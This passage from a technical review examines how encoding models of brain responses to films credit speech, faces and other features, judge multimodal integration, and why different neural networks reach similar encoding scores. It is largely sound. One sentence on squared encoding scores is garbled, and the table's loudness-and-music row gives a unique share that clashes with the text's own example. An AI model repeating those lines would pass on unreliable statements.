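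Variance partitioning is the standard way to separate the two. Researchers fit three models, one with each feature set and one with both, and measure the share of variance $R^2$ that each explains in unseen film. For speech $s$ and faces $f$, the parts unique to each and the part they share are

$$U_s = R^2_{s+f} - R^2_f, \qquad U_f = R^2_{s+f} - R^2_s, \qquad C = R^2_s + R^2_f - R^2_{s+f}$$

In the example, $R^2_s$ is 1, $R^2_f$ is 0.64 and the joint model also explains all the variance. The variance unique to faces is therefore 0, the variance unique to speech is 0.36 and the shared variance is 0.64. The value for faces is correct. The shared variance is ambiguous, because it would also be 0.64 for a region that responded only to faces, and the 0.36 would then be unique to faces.

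In a film where faces and speech varied independently, the face feature would score 0 in this region. Some ordinary films come close to this. A silent Chaplin film has faces without speech, and a narrated nature documentary has speech without faces. These out-of-distribution films are therefore more useful than their average score suggests, because a prediction that used faces as a proxy for voices should fail on both. Abdollahi and colleagues' model predicted auditory cortex best on one such documentary, *Planet Earth*. They interpreted this as sensitivity to sound that matches the picture. A simpler possibility is that the clip consists largely of one clear voice, which Whisper represents well.

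With video, sound and text, the partition has seven parts (one for each modality, one for each pair and one common to all three) and needs seven fitted models. For two sets of language features, *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) estimates each $R^2$ by squaring the encoding score on held-out data. To test whether a part is larger than expected by chance, it recomputes the partition 1,000 times on data shuffled in blocks, which keep neighbouring brain images together. However, squaring gives a prediction that goes down when the signal goes up the same $R^2$ as an equally strong correct one.

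### What a partition can miss

The face feature had a unique variance of exactly 0 only because the speech feature was perfect, which network features never are. If the speech feature instead correlated at 0.9 with what the region responds to, and its errors were unrelated to faces, the face feature would help to predict the speech response that the speech feature missed. Its unique share would be about 5 per cent. In a large dataset, that share would be highly statistically significant even though the region does not respond to faces.

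A feature can even have unique variance when it is unrelated to the response. Suppose one feature is the loudness of the soundtrack, which is the sum of speech and background music, and the other is the music alone. Speech and music vary independently and by equal amounts. Loudness explains half of the speech region's response and music explains none of it. Together they explain all of it, because the regression can subtract the music from the loudness to recover the speech. Music therefore has a unique variance of 0.5, and the shared variance is −0.5.

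| Case | First feature alone | Second alone | Both | Unique to first | Unique to second | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect speech feature, faces | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Imperfect speech feature, faces | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Loudness, music | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Statisticians call this suppression. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) warns that it can inflate the variance explained by the joint model and so overstate unique variance. This matters less in that study because the unique contributions were already very small.

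Unique variance can be negative when adding a feature set worsens predictions on unseen data. This happened in *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models*, the fMRI study of people playing games, which compared features from the same network under a reasoning prompt and an action prompt. For the action model, the variance unique to the reasoning prompt was between −6 and −14 per cent of what the joint model explained in seven groups of brain regions. The study calls these features "actively redundant", but the negative values more plausibly arose because the regression had more weights to fit and no new information to fit them to. Banded ridge regression reduces this problem by shrinking the weights on the unhelpful feature set. In both models, the two prompts shared 74 to 85 per cent of the explained variance, so most of the prediction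 couldn't be assigned to either prompt.

Huang and colleagues avoided a large unassigned share in their study of young viewers by using the product measure, which divides the joint $R^2$ completely among the feature sets. In one common form, set $b$ gets

$$P_b = \frac{\sum_t \hat{y}_b(t)\,\big(2y(t)-\hat{y}(t)\big)}{\sum_t y(t)^2}$$

where $\hat{y}_b$ is the part of the prediction that comes from set $b$, and every signal has an average of zero. The shares add up to $R^2$, which makes for clean maps. But the measure divides the shared variance according to the fitted weights, and ridge regression spreads weight over correlated features for reasons that have nothing to do with the brain.

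Their results illustrate the effect of correlated content. The AlexNet features, which mostly reflect edges and local contrast, predicted the default mode and control networks about as well as many visual areas. The default mode network is not thought to respond to edges. More probably, the edges in a picture change when the scene or the characters do, and the regression used them as a proxy for the story.

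### Removing features from a network

Partitioning compares two feature sets from outside. Researchers who want to know why a multimodal network predicts well often remove one modality's information from its features instead. In the residual method, they use ridge regression to predict the multimodal features $M$ from the single-modality features $X$ and keep only what the prediction misses:

$$E = M - X\hat{B}$$

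They then fit the encoding model to $E$ and measure how far the score falls. In the example with faces and speech, removing the face feature from the speech feature lowers the score from 1 to 0.6. The square of 0.6 is 0.36, which equals the unique variance of speech. The 40 per cent drop therefore shows only that faces and speech overlap in this film, not that the region responds to faces.

The method can also remove too little. *Multi-modal brain encoding models for multi-modal stimuli* (Oota, Pahwa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a linear removal is enough because the encoding model is linear too. That holds for anything the encoding model could get from a weighted sum of the features in $X$. But suppose $X$ contains the direction in which each character is looking, and the multimodal network computes whether two characters are looking at each other. No weighted sum of the two directions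 gives that, so the removal leaves it in the residual. The residual would then predict responses in a region sensitive to eye contact, and this would look like an effect of combining modalities even though the information came entirely from the picture. Ridge regression also leaves some linear information from $X$ in the residual, because its penalty shrinks the part that is subtracted.

Oota and colleagues checked their removal of the video features by correlating the multimodal features with their prediction from the video features. They took the low correlation, 0.56, as a sign that the removal had worked. It seems instead to show that the video features account for only about 31 per cent of the variance in the multimodal ones. Trying to recover the video features from the residual would be a more direct check.

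Another option is to rerun the same network with an input left out. This avoids the residual method's linear limit, but the network may behave oddly if it rarely met such inputs in training. TRIBE's training partly guards against this by randomly zeroing modalities, although at the default setting only about one training example in ten contained a single modality. This training let d'Ascoli and colleagues zero out two of the three modalities at a time and map which remaining one predicted each parcel best. Sound predicted best around the temporal gyrus, video in the occipital and parts of the parietal cortex, and text in large parts of the parietal and prefrontal lobes.

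Masking the inputs of a finished model shows how much that model relies on a modality, whereas retraining shows how much the modality can predict by itself. If the transcript and the soundtrack carry the same information about speech, the trained model may depend mostly on the transcript, and masking would then underestimate how informative the soundtrack is.

### Responding to several modalities or integrating them

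Even a perfect division of the credit would leave open whether a region integrates the modalities. Suppose that a voxel contains some neurons that respond only to voices and others that respond only to faces. Its signal is then roughly a sum:

$$y = a\,s + b\,f$$

Voice and face features will each predict this voxel, each will have unique variance, and the two together will beat either one. Yet no neuron in it combines them. Strong evidence of integration would be an interaction, in which the response to a face and a voice together differs from the sum of the responses to each:

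$$y = a\,s + b\,f + c\,(s \times f)$$

An interaction is a strict criterion for integration. A neuron that only adds visual and auditory inputs also integrates them in the ordinary sense, but fMRI can't distinguish it from separate visual and auditory neurons in the same voxel. A region may also respond to meaning regardless of its source, for example to a wedding whether the viewer sees the dress or hears the vows. Both the video and the text features would then predict its response.

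d'Ascoli and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from TRIBE v2 than this allows. They coloured each point of the brain by the scores of the text-only, sound-only and video-only models, and they write that the mixing of colours "quantifies multisensory integration". One of the mixed areas, where text and sound both predict well, is the superior temporal lobe. But the transcript and the soundtrack both carry the speech, so an area that processes nothing except speech would get the same mixed colour. *Uncovering Brain-Like Hierarchical Patterns in Vision-Language Models through fMRI-Based Neural Encoding* (2025) reads overlap in a similar way. The text and vision branches of METER, a vision-language network, predicted largely the same brain areas, which the study takes as a sign that the network can simulate multimodal integration. It also points out that METER's design mixes the two branches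 heavily, and this would produce the overlap whatever the brain does.

A gain from combining modalities also doesn't show that a model captures interactions between them, because adding up separate predictions from each modality would produce a gain too. The TRIBE team nonetheless draws that conclusion from its model's gains. MedARC's model adds up separate predictions and scored nearly as well in the challenge, although two of its five networks mix modalities internally. Scotti and Tripathy report that Eren and colleagues combined modalities by simple averaging, and that learned weights and attention didn't do better. To measure how much interactions contribute in TRIBE, one could train a separate transformer for each of the three modalities, add their predictions and see how far the full model beats the sum.

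### Tests with video-and-language networks

Dong and Toneva (2023), in *Vision-Language Integration in Multimodal Video Transformers (Partially) Aligns with the Brain*, separate cross-modal connections, the information that related modalities share, from multimodal interactions, the new information that arises only when the modalities come together. Their test used MERLOT Reserve, a network trained on 20 million YouTube videos, and fMRI from six people watching *Friends*. The network received 35-second clips with pictures and sound, sound only, or pictures only.

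Adding the pictures to the sound improved predictions in language regions, most clearly in the angular gyrus, the right middle frontal gyrus and the posterior cingulate cortex. The network learns by predicting masked stretches of words and sound. When Dong and Toneva removed the information about what was masked, the advantage vanished in the angular gyrus but remained in the other two regions. Pictures probably improve predictions in the angular gyrus by helping the network work out what people are saying.

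To test for interactions between sound and pictures, the researchers removed the sound-only and pictures-only features from the joint features. The remainder predicted no language region better than a random baseline did. This null result is not strong, because it rests on 1,075 brain images per person and the researchers picked the delay of the brain response by inspection instead of fitting it. They also point out that someone watching a sitcom may not need to combine the modalities in most scenes.

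They then trained the network further on questions about TV clips, which should require both inputs. Predictions of the angular gyrus improved, and this time the leftover features predicted it better than the baseline. The improvement was mostly in the early and middle layers. The top layers, which were the best at answering the questions, became worse at predicting the brain. This is the most direct fMRI evidence for integration in any of these studies, but the retrained network could still answer many of the questions with one input missing, so the training did not necessarily teach it to combine them. The positive result also comes from 400 question clips and five people, while the null result comes from the larger set, so comparing them doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the training.

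Oota and colleagues compared two kinds of multimodal network. They used the same training films and test films as in their later study of clip length. ImageBind has a separate encoder for each modality and learns to place matching inputs close together, while TVLT processes video and speech in one joint encoder. On average across the brain, ImageBind predicted responses more accurately than both the video-only and the speech-only networks. TVLT outperformed only the speech-only networks, though the two multimodal networks did not differ significantly from each other. On average across visual regions, neither was more accurate than the video-only networks.

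Removing video features from ImageBind lowered its scores in the angular gyrus and the motion area MT, but removing speech features did not. For TVLT, removing either one lowered scores slightly. In every case, much of the prediction accuracy remained, and Oota and colleagues conclude that the regions process information beyond the single-modality features. The conclusion holds for the video and speech networks they tested, but the multimodal networks were trained differently, and ImageBind may have learned better visual features. The remaining accuracy could then come from the pictures alone, as in the example of eye contact. Comparing multimodal and single-modality versions of the same network would be more informative.

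*Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (Subramaniam et al., 2024) included such a comparison, using recordings from 1,090 electrodes inside the brains of seven epilepsy patients, aged 4 to 19, who each watched a feature film. Electrodes measure electrical activity directly, so the slow blood response isn't a problem. The researchers paired film frames with dialogue at the start of words and at scene cuts, then tested how well different networks predicted the activity around each.

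They report signs of integration at 141 electrodes (12.94 per cent), the average of four weaker tests whose counts range from 60 to 218. Only 12 electrodes passed the stricter test, in which a multimodal network had to beat every single-modality network both at word onsets and at scene cuts. At those 12, the multimodal networks also beat two models that joined a vision network's features to a language network's. The summary table gives 28 electrodes for this last test, which must be an error, because only the 12 were eligible.

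The controlled comparison used SLIP, a family of networks with the same architecture and training images, in which one version learned from images alone and another from images and captions. The caption-trained version predicted responses better at 28 electrodes for both kinds of moment. This rules out size and architecture as explanations, but both versions received only the film frames when predicting brain responses. The electrodes that the caption-trained version predicts better could therefore be purely visual, responding to the kinds of object that captions tend to name. The comparison shows that learning from language produces visual features that fit some brain areas better, but it isn't evidence that those areas combine what the patient sees with what the patient hears.

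The 12 electrodes that passed the strict test are better evidence. Subramaniam and colleagues also found that their multimodal networks were worse than the single-modality ones at predicting the next word and at classifying scenes, so the advantage probably doesn't come from better features for one modality. The largest cluster of multimodal electrodes, counting those from the weaker tests, lay around the temporoparietal junction. This is close to the angular gyrus, where Dong and Toneva found their effect, and to the area where TRIBE v2 gained the most from combining modalities. This part of the cortex is the best candidate for integration during films, because electrodes and fMRI agree on it, as do quite different networks. It is also the most likely place to find a region that responds to meaning from any source. The results of these studies fit either explanation, because the pictures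 and dialogue in an ordinary film are nearly always about the same thing.

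## Why different networks can reach the same score

Near-ties are common in the film results. For example, the top five Algonauts teams scored almost the same, as did Llama 3.2 and V-JEPA 2 in MedARC's comparison. Averaging over parcels may explain some of these near-ties. But two networks that compute quite different things can tie even in a single parcel, because the regression recombines each network's activations before the comparison with the brain.

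### What a linear map ignores

Suppose a region's response is the sum of two signals, $y = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ follows speech and $x_2$ follows on-screen movement. The two signals are independent and have equal variance, and the recording has no noise. Three networks represent the film differently.

| Network | Units | Weights that reproduce the region |
|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 and 1 |
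| B | $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ | 1 and 0 |
| C | $x_1$, $x_2$ and 100 signals that the region never uses | 1, 1 and 100 zeros |

With enough film, Networks A, B and C all get an encoding score of 1. Network A keeps speech and movement separate and has no unit that behaves like the region. Network B has a unit that matches the region exactly. In Network C, nearly all the units represent things that don't affect the region.

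The tie between A and B is an instance of a general rule. If $X$ is a table of features and $A$ is any invertible matrix that mixes its columns, then

$$Xw = (XA)(A^{-1}w)$$

so any prediction that one set of features can make, the mixed set can make too, with different weights. Ordinary regression can't tell $X$ from $XA$. Ridge regression is slightly less indifferent, because its penalty falls hardest on directions that vary little. Mixing that stretches some directions and squeezes others can therefore change the score, but a pure rotation can't.

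The score can rule out some networks. In a region that responds equally to speech and movement, a network that tracks only movement would miss half of the response and score 0.71 if the two were uncorrelated. But speech and movement tend to occur together in real films, and if they correlate at 0.8, the same network scores 0.95.

Researchers encountered this problem before deep networks were common. *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models* (2015) compared three descriptions of photographs as predictors of fMRI responses in scene-selective areas: the strength of patterns at different scales and orientations, the distance to the main objects, and the categories of the scene and its objects. Categories predicted the responses slightly better, but the three descriptions mostly explained the same variance. The researchers concluded that any or all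 of them could be a plausible account of these areas.

### Predicting the network from the brain

An encoding score measures how well a network's features predict the brain's response, so a hundred irrelevant signals barely lower network C's score. Predicting the network's units from the brain's response reveals them. In the example, the region's response explains half the variance of each unit in network A. In network B it explains all the variance of one unit and none of the other. In network C it explains half the variance of two units and none of the other hundred, so the average across units falls to about 1 per cent.

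A and B have the same average reverse score, 50 per cent, so only the unit-by-unit results distinguish them. A low reverse score may mean that the region lacks the signal, or that its neurons carry speech and movement separately while the scanner records only the sum. The second possibility is a serious concern for film studies that average voxels into parcels. Noise also lowers reverse scores, because the noisy recordings are the predictors in this direction.

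*Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) applies the method to recordings from individual neurons. It fits ridge regressions in both directions and ranks the network's units by how well the neurons predict them. It then recomputes both scores separately for the top 20 per cent, called "common units", and the bottom 20 per cent, called "unique units". This shows whether a good forward score depends on the units that the brain also seems to have.

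Predicting network features from brain responses, the reverse of the usual direction, can help tell networks apart, depending on the mapping. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) compared four image networks with recordings from mouse visual cortex. A strict mapping that pairs units with neurons separated the networks better than one that mixes units freely when predicting the brain from the networks, but the freer mapping did better in the reverse direction. Averaging the two directions made the mappings roughly equal, and using both directions could separate the networks more than the usual direction alone.

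### Tests in which the right answer is known

When two networks predict a brain area's responses equally well, they may be equally good models of it, or the method may be unable to identify the better one. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because nobody knows the true model of a brain area. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, separated them by replacing the brain with a network whose design they knew.

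The researchers used six image networks with very different designs, including AlexNet and ResNet18, which are convolutional (they apply the same small filters across the picture), CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections, and a vision transformer. One network stood in for the brain as the prediction target. The researchers recorded 3,000 units from each of its layers as it processed 3,200 images of synthetic objects, then used ridge regression to predict those units from each of the six candidates. One candidate always had the same architecture as the target, usually with a different random starting point in training. The recordings had no noise and no blood response, so prediction was far easier than with any brain recording.

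For most target layers, the correct architecture had the highest median score, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a wrong one did. When ResNet18 stood in for the brain, for example, CORnet-S best predicted some of its layers. A neuroscientist who trusted the ranking would have concluded that the system had recurrent connections, which ResNet18 does not have.

Han and colleagues also asked whether the score could identify a network's broad type of design. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers as predictors of three targets that were not among the candidates. In ten target layers, the scores of the two types did not differ significantly. Even where the averages differed, the scores of individual networks overlapped a great deal, so the result could depend on which convolutional network and which transformer a researcher picked.

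Scores on real recordings differed even less between networks. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict neurons in macaque visual cortex, the scores of very different networks had a standard deviation of 0.021 in area V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where object recognition is thought to culminate. In V1, however, networks built to mimic its known properties clearly beat the rest. AlexNet also predicted the macaque neurons about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet, so a higher score is poor evidence that another network is closer to the brain.

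Han and colleagues also offer an optimistic reading. Regression identified the right network more often than not, and it was more accurate for deeper layers and for realistic images than for textures and noise. The difference between image sets may be partly due to sample size, since the texture set had only 135 images and the others had about 3,000. Centred kernel alignment, a measure that compares how two systems relate the images to one another without fitting weights, always ranked the correct architecture first, though sometimes narrowly.

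All of this concerns still images, but the pattern is common. The spectral study described next cites, among others, a comparison by Conwell and colleagues as evidence that vision networks with many different architectures and training procedures predict neural responses about equally well.

### What the score depends on

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, worked out mathematically how such ties arise. Their theory describes the features as a set of independent directions, as in the earlier account of ridge regression. Write $\lambda_i$ for the amount by which the features vary along direction $i$, and $W_i$ for the share of the brain's response that lies along it. After fitting on $p$ images, the prediction error, as a share of the response, is

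$$E(p) = \sum_i W_i\,E_i(p), \qquad E_i(p) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\kappa}{p\lambda_i+\kappa}\right)^2$$

The term in brackets is the part of the weight that a ridge penalty of size $\kappa$ would remove. This effective penalty satisfies

$$\kappa = \alpha + \kappa\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{p\lambda_i+\kappa}$$

where $\alpha$ is the penalty the researcher chose. Every direction in the features adds to the sum, which is how network C pays for its hundred irrelevant signals when images are scarce. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ depends on the $\lambda_i$ and is the same for all directions.

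The score therefore depends on how a network's variance is spread over directions and how much the brain's response overlaps with the directions in which its features vary most. Two networks can reach the same error with different overlaps. If both have the same spread, $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ are equal, and the shared factor can be left out. The error is then 0.01 for a strong direction with $p\lambda = 9\kappa$, 0.25 for a middling one with $p\lambda = \kappa$, and 1 for a direction in which the features don't vary at all.

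| Network | Share of the response along strong / middling / absent directions | Error | Error with twice the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 76% / 0 / 24% | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Q | 0 / 100% / 0 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Network P strongly represents most of the response but lacks the rest, while network Q weakly represents all of it. They score the same at one dataset size, but with twice as many images and $\kappa$ held fixed, Q's error is less than half of P's. Canatar and colleagues warn that the ranking of networks may change with the number of images used for fitting. So two networks that score the same when fitted to ten hours of film might score differently when fitted to sixty.

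They also describe how the error is distributed. If $e_i = W_iE_i$ is the error left along direction $i$, then

$$E = R\sqrt{D}, \qquad R = \sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_i e_i\right)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}$$

An error of 0.2 has $R = 0.2$ and $D = 1$ if it is concentrated in one direction, and $R = 0.02$ and $D = 100$ if it is spread evenly over 100 directions.

The team tested the theory on 516 layers from 32 image networks, using recordings from neurons in V1, V2, V4 and IT. The predicted errors matched the measured ones very closely in V4 and IT ($R^2 = 0.97$) and well in V1 and V2 (0.90). Networks with similar errors often differed in $R$ and $D$. For example, ResNet50 and a version trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input had about the same error in V2, V4 and IT, but the resistant version's error was concentrated in fewer directions.

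However, $R$ and $D$ covered a narrower range than the team had expected. The networks clustered in one part of the possible space, either because their designs share some bias or because the two quantities are mathematically linked. The theory also assumes that the brain responds identically to every repeat of a stimulus, but the BOLD signal varies considerably between repeats. Extending the theory to film would require adding noise and accounting for the similarity between consecutive brain images.

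### The dispute over dimensionality

A simpler explanation of high scores is that some networks just have more directions to offer the regression. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found that networks whose responses to images spread over more dimensions tended to predict visual cortex better, in both monkey recordings and human fMRI. This surprised them, because a common view holds that good networks compress images into few dimensions. The usual measure, effective dimensionality, is

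$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

which is 100 for a network that varies equally in 100 directions and close to 1 for a network dominated by a single direction.

Canatar and colleagues found no good correlation between $D_{\text{eff}}$ and prediction error in their data. They hadn't expected one, because the formula uses only the $\lambda_i$ and not the overlap with the brain, $W_i$. To see which mattered more, they combined the $\lambda_i$ of one network with the $W_i$ of another and computed the resulting error. For IT, the $W_i$ mattered more. For V1, the $\lambda_i$ did, and those from a network's first layer gave lower errors than those from its last layer, whichever $W_i$ they were paired with. A high $D_{\text{eff}}$ may well help in some areas and datasets, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good score.

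Language research has the same dispute. Cheng and colleagues found a link between a layer's dimension and its encoding score, while Lin and colleagues' comparison with size-matched untrained models supports the other side. The rival explanation, next-word prediction, did even worse in recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface than in fMRI. If it were right, layers with larger prediction errors should have lower encoding scores, but in the electrode recordings they tended to have slightly higher ones (a rank correlation of 0.21).

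### Scores from untrained networks

The features of a network with random weights usually predict some brain activity, because each unit computes some mixture of the pixels and the regression can pick the mixtures that happen to follow the response. In Raugel and colleagues' study of people viewing photographs, DINOv3 had a mean encoding score of 0.03 before training and 0.09 after it. Size made less difference than training. Among versions of the network with a matched training schedule, the largest scored 0.107 and the smallest 0.096, although the largest has about fifty times as many parameters.

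The gap between trained and untrained networks also varies by brain area. Canatar and colleagues found it small in V1 and larger in V2, V4 and IT, where training mainly aligned the network's directions with the neural response. One interpretation is that the architecture already resembles the brain in some way. *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment* (Wang and Ponce, 2025) discusses a study in which the structure of convolutional networks helped to explain their match with the brain before any training. This interpretation is plausible for early vision, where local filters repeated across the image resemble what neurons do, but would be less plausible for a network that predicts regions sensitive to plot.

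Even when a trained and an untrained network tie, they may not predict the same thing. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, looked at which parts of a region's response a prediction recovers. They used fMRI from eight people who each saw 515 photographs several times. For each visual region, they split the repeated viewings into two halves and found the patterns across voxels that one half could reliably predict in the other. On average, three such patterns carried 89 per cent of the total weight. They then measured how much of each pattern appeared in predictions from a network or another person's brain.

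In some cases, pretrained and random networks had similar scores but recovered different patterns. Another person's brain responses recovered about 96 per cent of the leading pattern and a weighted average of 87 per cent of the top ten, so people largely share these patterns. Because a few patterns dominate, a network can get most of its score by capturing two or three of them.

Untrained features can match those of a trained language model for reasons that have little to do with language. In Jia's controlled tests, random features with as many dimensions as the language model's were among the controls that most often scored best. Jia ran four kinds of test, one of which checked whether a model's pattern of scores across brain locations resembled another brain's. None of the 146 combined results passed. At least the pattern test can be passed, because brain recordings from one run passed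 it in 744 of 864 comparisons when Jia put them in the model's place. Those recordings came from Brain Treebank, a dataset of people watching films, but films supplied only 18 of the 414 comparisons of prediction accuracy.

*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) found a milder version of this. Positive scores and gains over simple features were widespread, but only some of the models met the study's stricter standard for prediction.

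### Feature discovery

If networks can reach the same score for many reasons, the properties that high scorers share are weak evidence of how the brain works. Antonello and Huth demonstrated this with 97 sets of language features, taken from word vectors, language models, translation models and systems that label grammar. They fitted each set to fMRI recordings of five people listening to about five hours of podcasts. Features that better predicted the next word tended to have higher encoding scores (a correlation of 0.85). Other researchers had used such a correlation to argue that the brain is also built to predict words.

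Antonello and Huth then measured the generality of each set of features by how well it could reproduce the other 96, and found that this correlated with the encoding score at 0.86. How well each set could reproduce the activations of a network that translates English into German also correlated with the encoding score, at 0.78. Inferring the brain's purpose from such correlations would imply that it listens to English in order to translate it into German, which is implausible because none of the participants spoke German fluently.

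They argue that predicting the next word is one way to discover useful features of language, and learning to translate is another. The argument fits the spectral theory, since a network with a wide range of language features is more likely to have strong directions that overlap with a given region's response. But 0.85 and 0.86 don't differ significantly, so they can't show that generality is the cause either.

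Their result that the layers best at predicting words are not the best models of the brain left open whether some brain region might still be explained only by the last layer. They found no such region with GPT-2 Small, whose twelfth and last layer explained no significant variance beyond what the ninth did. They concede that the brain may still make predictions and that fMRI may be too coarse to detect them.

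Brain activity recorded before a word begins can be predicted from that word, and some researchers looked there for more direct evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) discusses work by Schönmann and colleagues, who found the same pattern in two systems that make no predictions. Neighbouring words are related, so the current word already carries some information about the next one. Removing the predictable part of the next word's features did not solve the problem.

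*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that in three languages, FastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers, predicted fMRI responses as well as or better than mBERT, a multilingual network that adjusts a word's representation to its context. Within mBERT, the context-sensitive last layer predicted responses better than the fixed input vectors, so context can improve a network's features without making the network a better predictor than a much simpler model.

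### Convergence as evidence

Networks with different designs may score alike because they have learned the same things, which the brain may have learned too. In the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues propose more generally that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations approach a common statistical model of the world. The brain learns about the same world, so it should approach the same model. On this view, researchers should not expect the score to single out one network, and the important finding is what the networks have in common.

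The best evidence that networks reach the same score partly because they share dimensions comes from *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025). Chen and Bonner examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from image networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and measured how far each dimension recurred in the other networks. The most widely shared dimensions were also the most similar to human fMRI responses to photographs. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain. The flexibility of regression alone would not explain why the shared dimensions match the brain better than the others.

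This can be reconciled with Elmoznino and Bonner's finding that high dimensionality helps, because a network that spreads its variance widely may be more likely to contain the few dimensions that matter. The two studies also used different measures, one scoring predictions for new images and the other scoring similarity of representations.

The convergence argument is weaker if the features that networks share are mostly simple ones. *Representation Biases* reports that networks of several kinds represent simple features, and features common in the training data, with more variance than others, even when they also use the others. Different networks might therefore agree on a few easy features that dominate any comparison, while the harder computations that distinguish them have little effect on the result. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) lists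 as an open question whether universal dimensions reflect object categories or simple properties such as edges and colours.

López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 fMRI studies, five of which used films or video clips, and judged that the evidence supports the convergence hypothesis. Several studies found that larger language models predict the brain better. But Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words came close to the best score, and that models trained on billions of words gained little. Convergence predicts such a plateau, but a test too insensitive to detect further improvement would also produce one.

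Some results can distinguish these two explanations. Shared dimensions should match the brain better than an equal number of network-specific ones, and brain responses should also predict them well. The type of training data should matter too, because networks learn the structure of the data they are trained on. Raugel and colleagues trained the same network on 10 million ordinary photographs, satellite images or pictures of cells, and the version trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain best. Most other comparisons lack this control because their networks all learned from similar photographs, so any structure they share may come from the dataset.

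Networks with similar scores should also be compared on unfamiliar images. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (2024), different networks predicted the responses of V4 neurons with scores from 0.68 to 0.84 for natural-looking images and from 0.35 to 0.61 for synthetic ones. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 0.16 to 0.26, so some of the networks' apparent agreement came from the choice of images.

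Researchers who use films could test the sensitivity of their method by following Han and colleagues' approach. They would simulate brain data by taking V-JEPA 2's activations, blurring them with a blood response, averaging them into parcels and adding realistic noise. They would then check whether the usual procedure picks V-JEPA 2 out of a set of video networks. Noise alone makes this hard. With the ceiling of about 0.45 estimated earlier, a network that would correlate at 0.95 with a noise-free response scores about 0.43, and one that would correlate at 0.90 scores about 0.41. That gap of 0.02 is smaller than the 0.03 gap between two sizes of InternVL3 in MedARC's tests.

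## Testing predicted responses with controlled stimuli

The features that could explain a brain region's response to a film tend to occur together, so several explanations remain possible even when an encoding model predicts the response very well. Experimenters solved the same problem in brain studies by using controlled stimuli, such as faces and houses flashed one at a time. In-silico experiments apply this solution to encoding models. Researchers give a model fitted to films the stimuli of a classic study, treat its predictions as if they were scanner data, and compare the resulting map with the one measured in people. If the model had learned to predict a face area's response from voices, its predictions should be wrong for a silent picture of a face.

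### Faces, places, bodies and words

d'Ascoli and colleagues tried this with TRIBE v2 and the Individual Brain Charting dataset, for which volunteers went through a long series of standard fMRI tasks. Several of the tasks are localizers, which find the region that responds more to one category than to others. The team turned each picture into a still video and presented one picture for a second every eight seconds, in random order. They used the model's output layer for unseen subjects, which predicts the response of a typical person.

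TRIBE v2 makes predictions for 20,484 points on the cortical surface, called vertices. For vertex $v$, the contrast for faces is the predicted response five seconds after a face appears, minus the average over the $K$ other categories:

$$C_v = \hat{y}_v^{\,\text{faces}}(5) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat{y}_v^{\,k}(5)$$

The maps picked out the fusiform face area for faces, the parahippocampal place area for places, the extrastriate body area for bodies and the visual word-form area for written characters, as in people. The team averaged the predicted and measured contrasts within each of 360 parcels and found significant correlations between the two sets of averages. This is good evidence that TRIBE v2's response to faces doesn't depend on the voices that accompany them in films. But the averaging removes any pattern finer than a parcel. Brief, isolated stimuli were also not entirely new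 to the model, since one of its four training datasets consists of three-second clips.

The language results also match textbook findings. Compared with other sounds, speech activated the auditory association cortex and, less strongly, Broca's area. Sentences about emotional pain, compared with sentences about physical pain, activated the temporo-parietal junction and the middle temporal gyrus. Sentences activated the left hemisphere more than word lists did, and complex sentences activated Broca's area more than simple ones.

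Some of these replications differ greatly from the original experiments. The team couldn't obtain the film for one speech localizer, so they compared Algonauts clips with and without speech, which is the kind of material the model had learned from. For the sentence tasks, they translated the French text into English and converted it to synthetic speech. In at least one of these tasks, the volunteers had read the words from a screen, so the test compares predicted responses to hearing English with measured responses to reading French. This makes agreement in regions that process meaning more impressive, but we can't learn much from the match in auditory and visual areas.

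The team also split the model's final layer into five independent components, each resembling a known brain network. One matched the areas that respond to motion, which gave an outside researcher a reason to study those areas more closely.

### An audit of three sensory maps

Early visual areas contain maps in which neighbouring points respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, and each hemisphere covers the opposite half of the field. The primary auditory cortex (A1) contains a similar map of tone frequency. MT+, a small group of areas around MT, responds more to moving images than to still ones. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026) tested TRIBE v2 for all three patterns.

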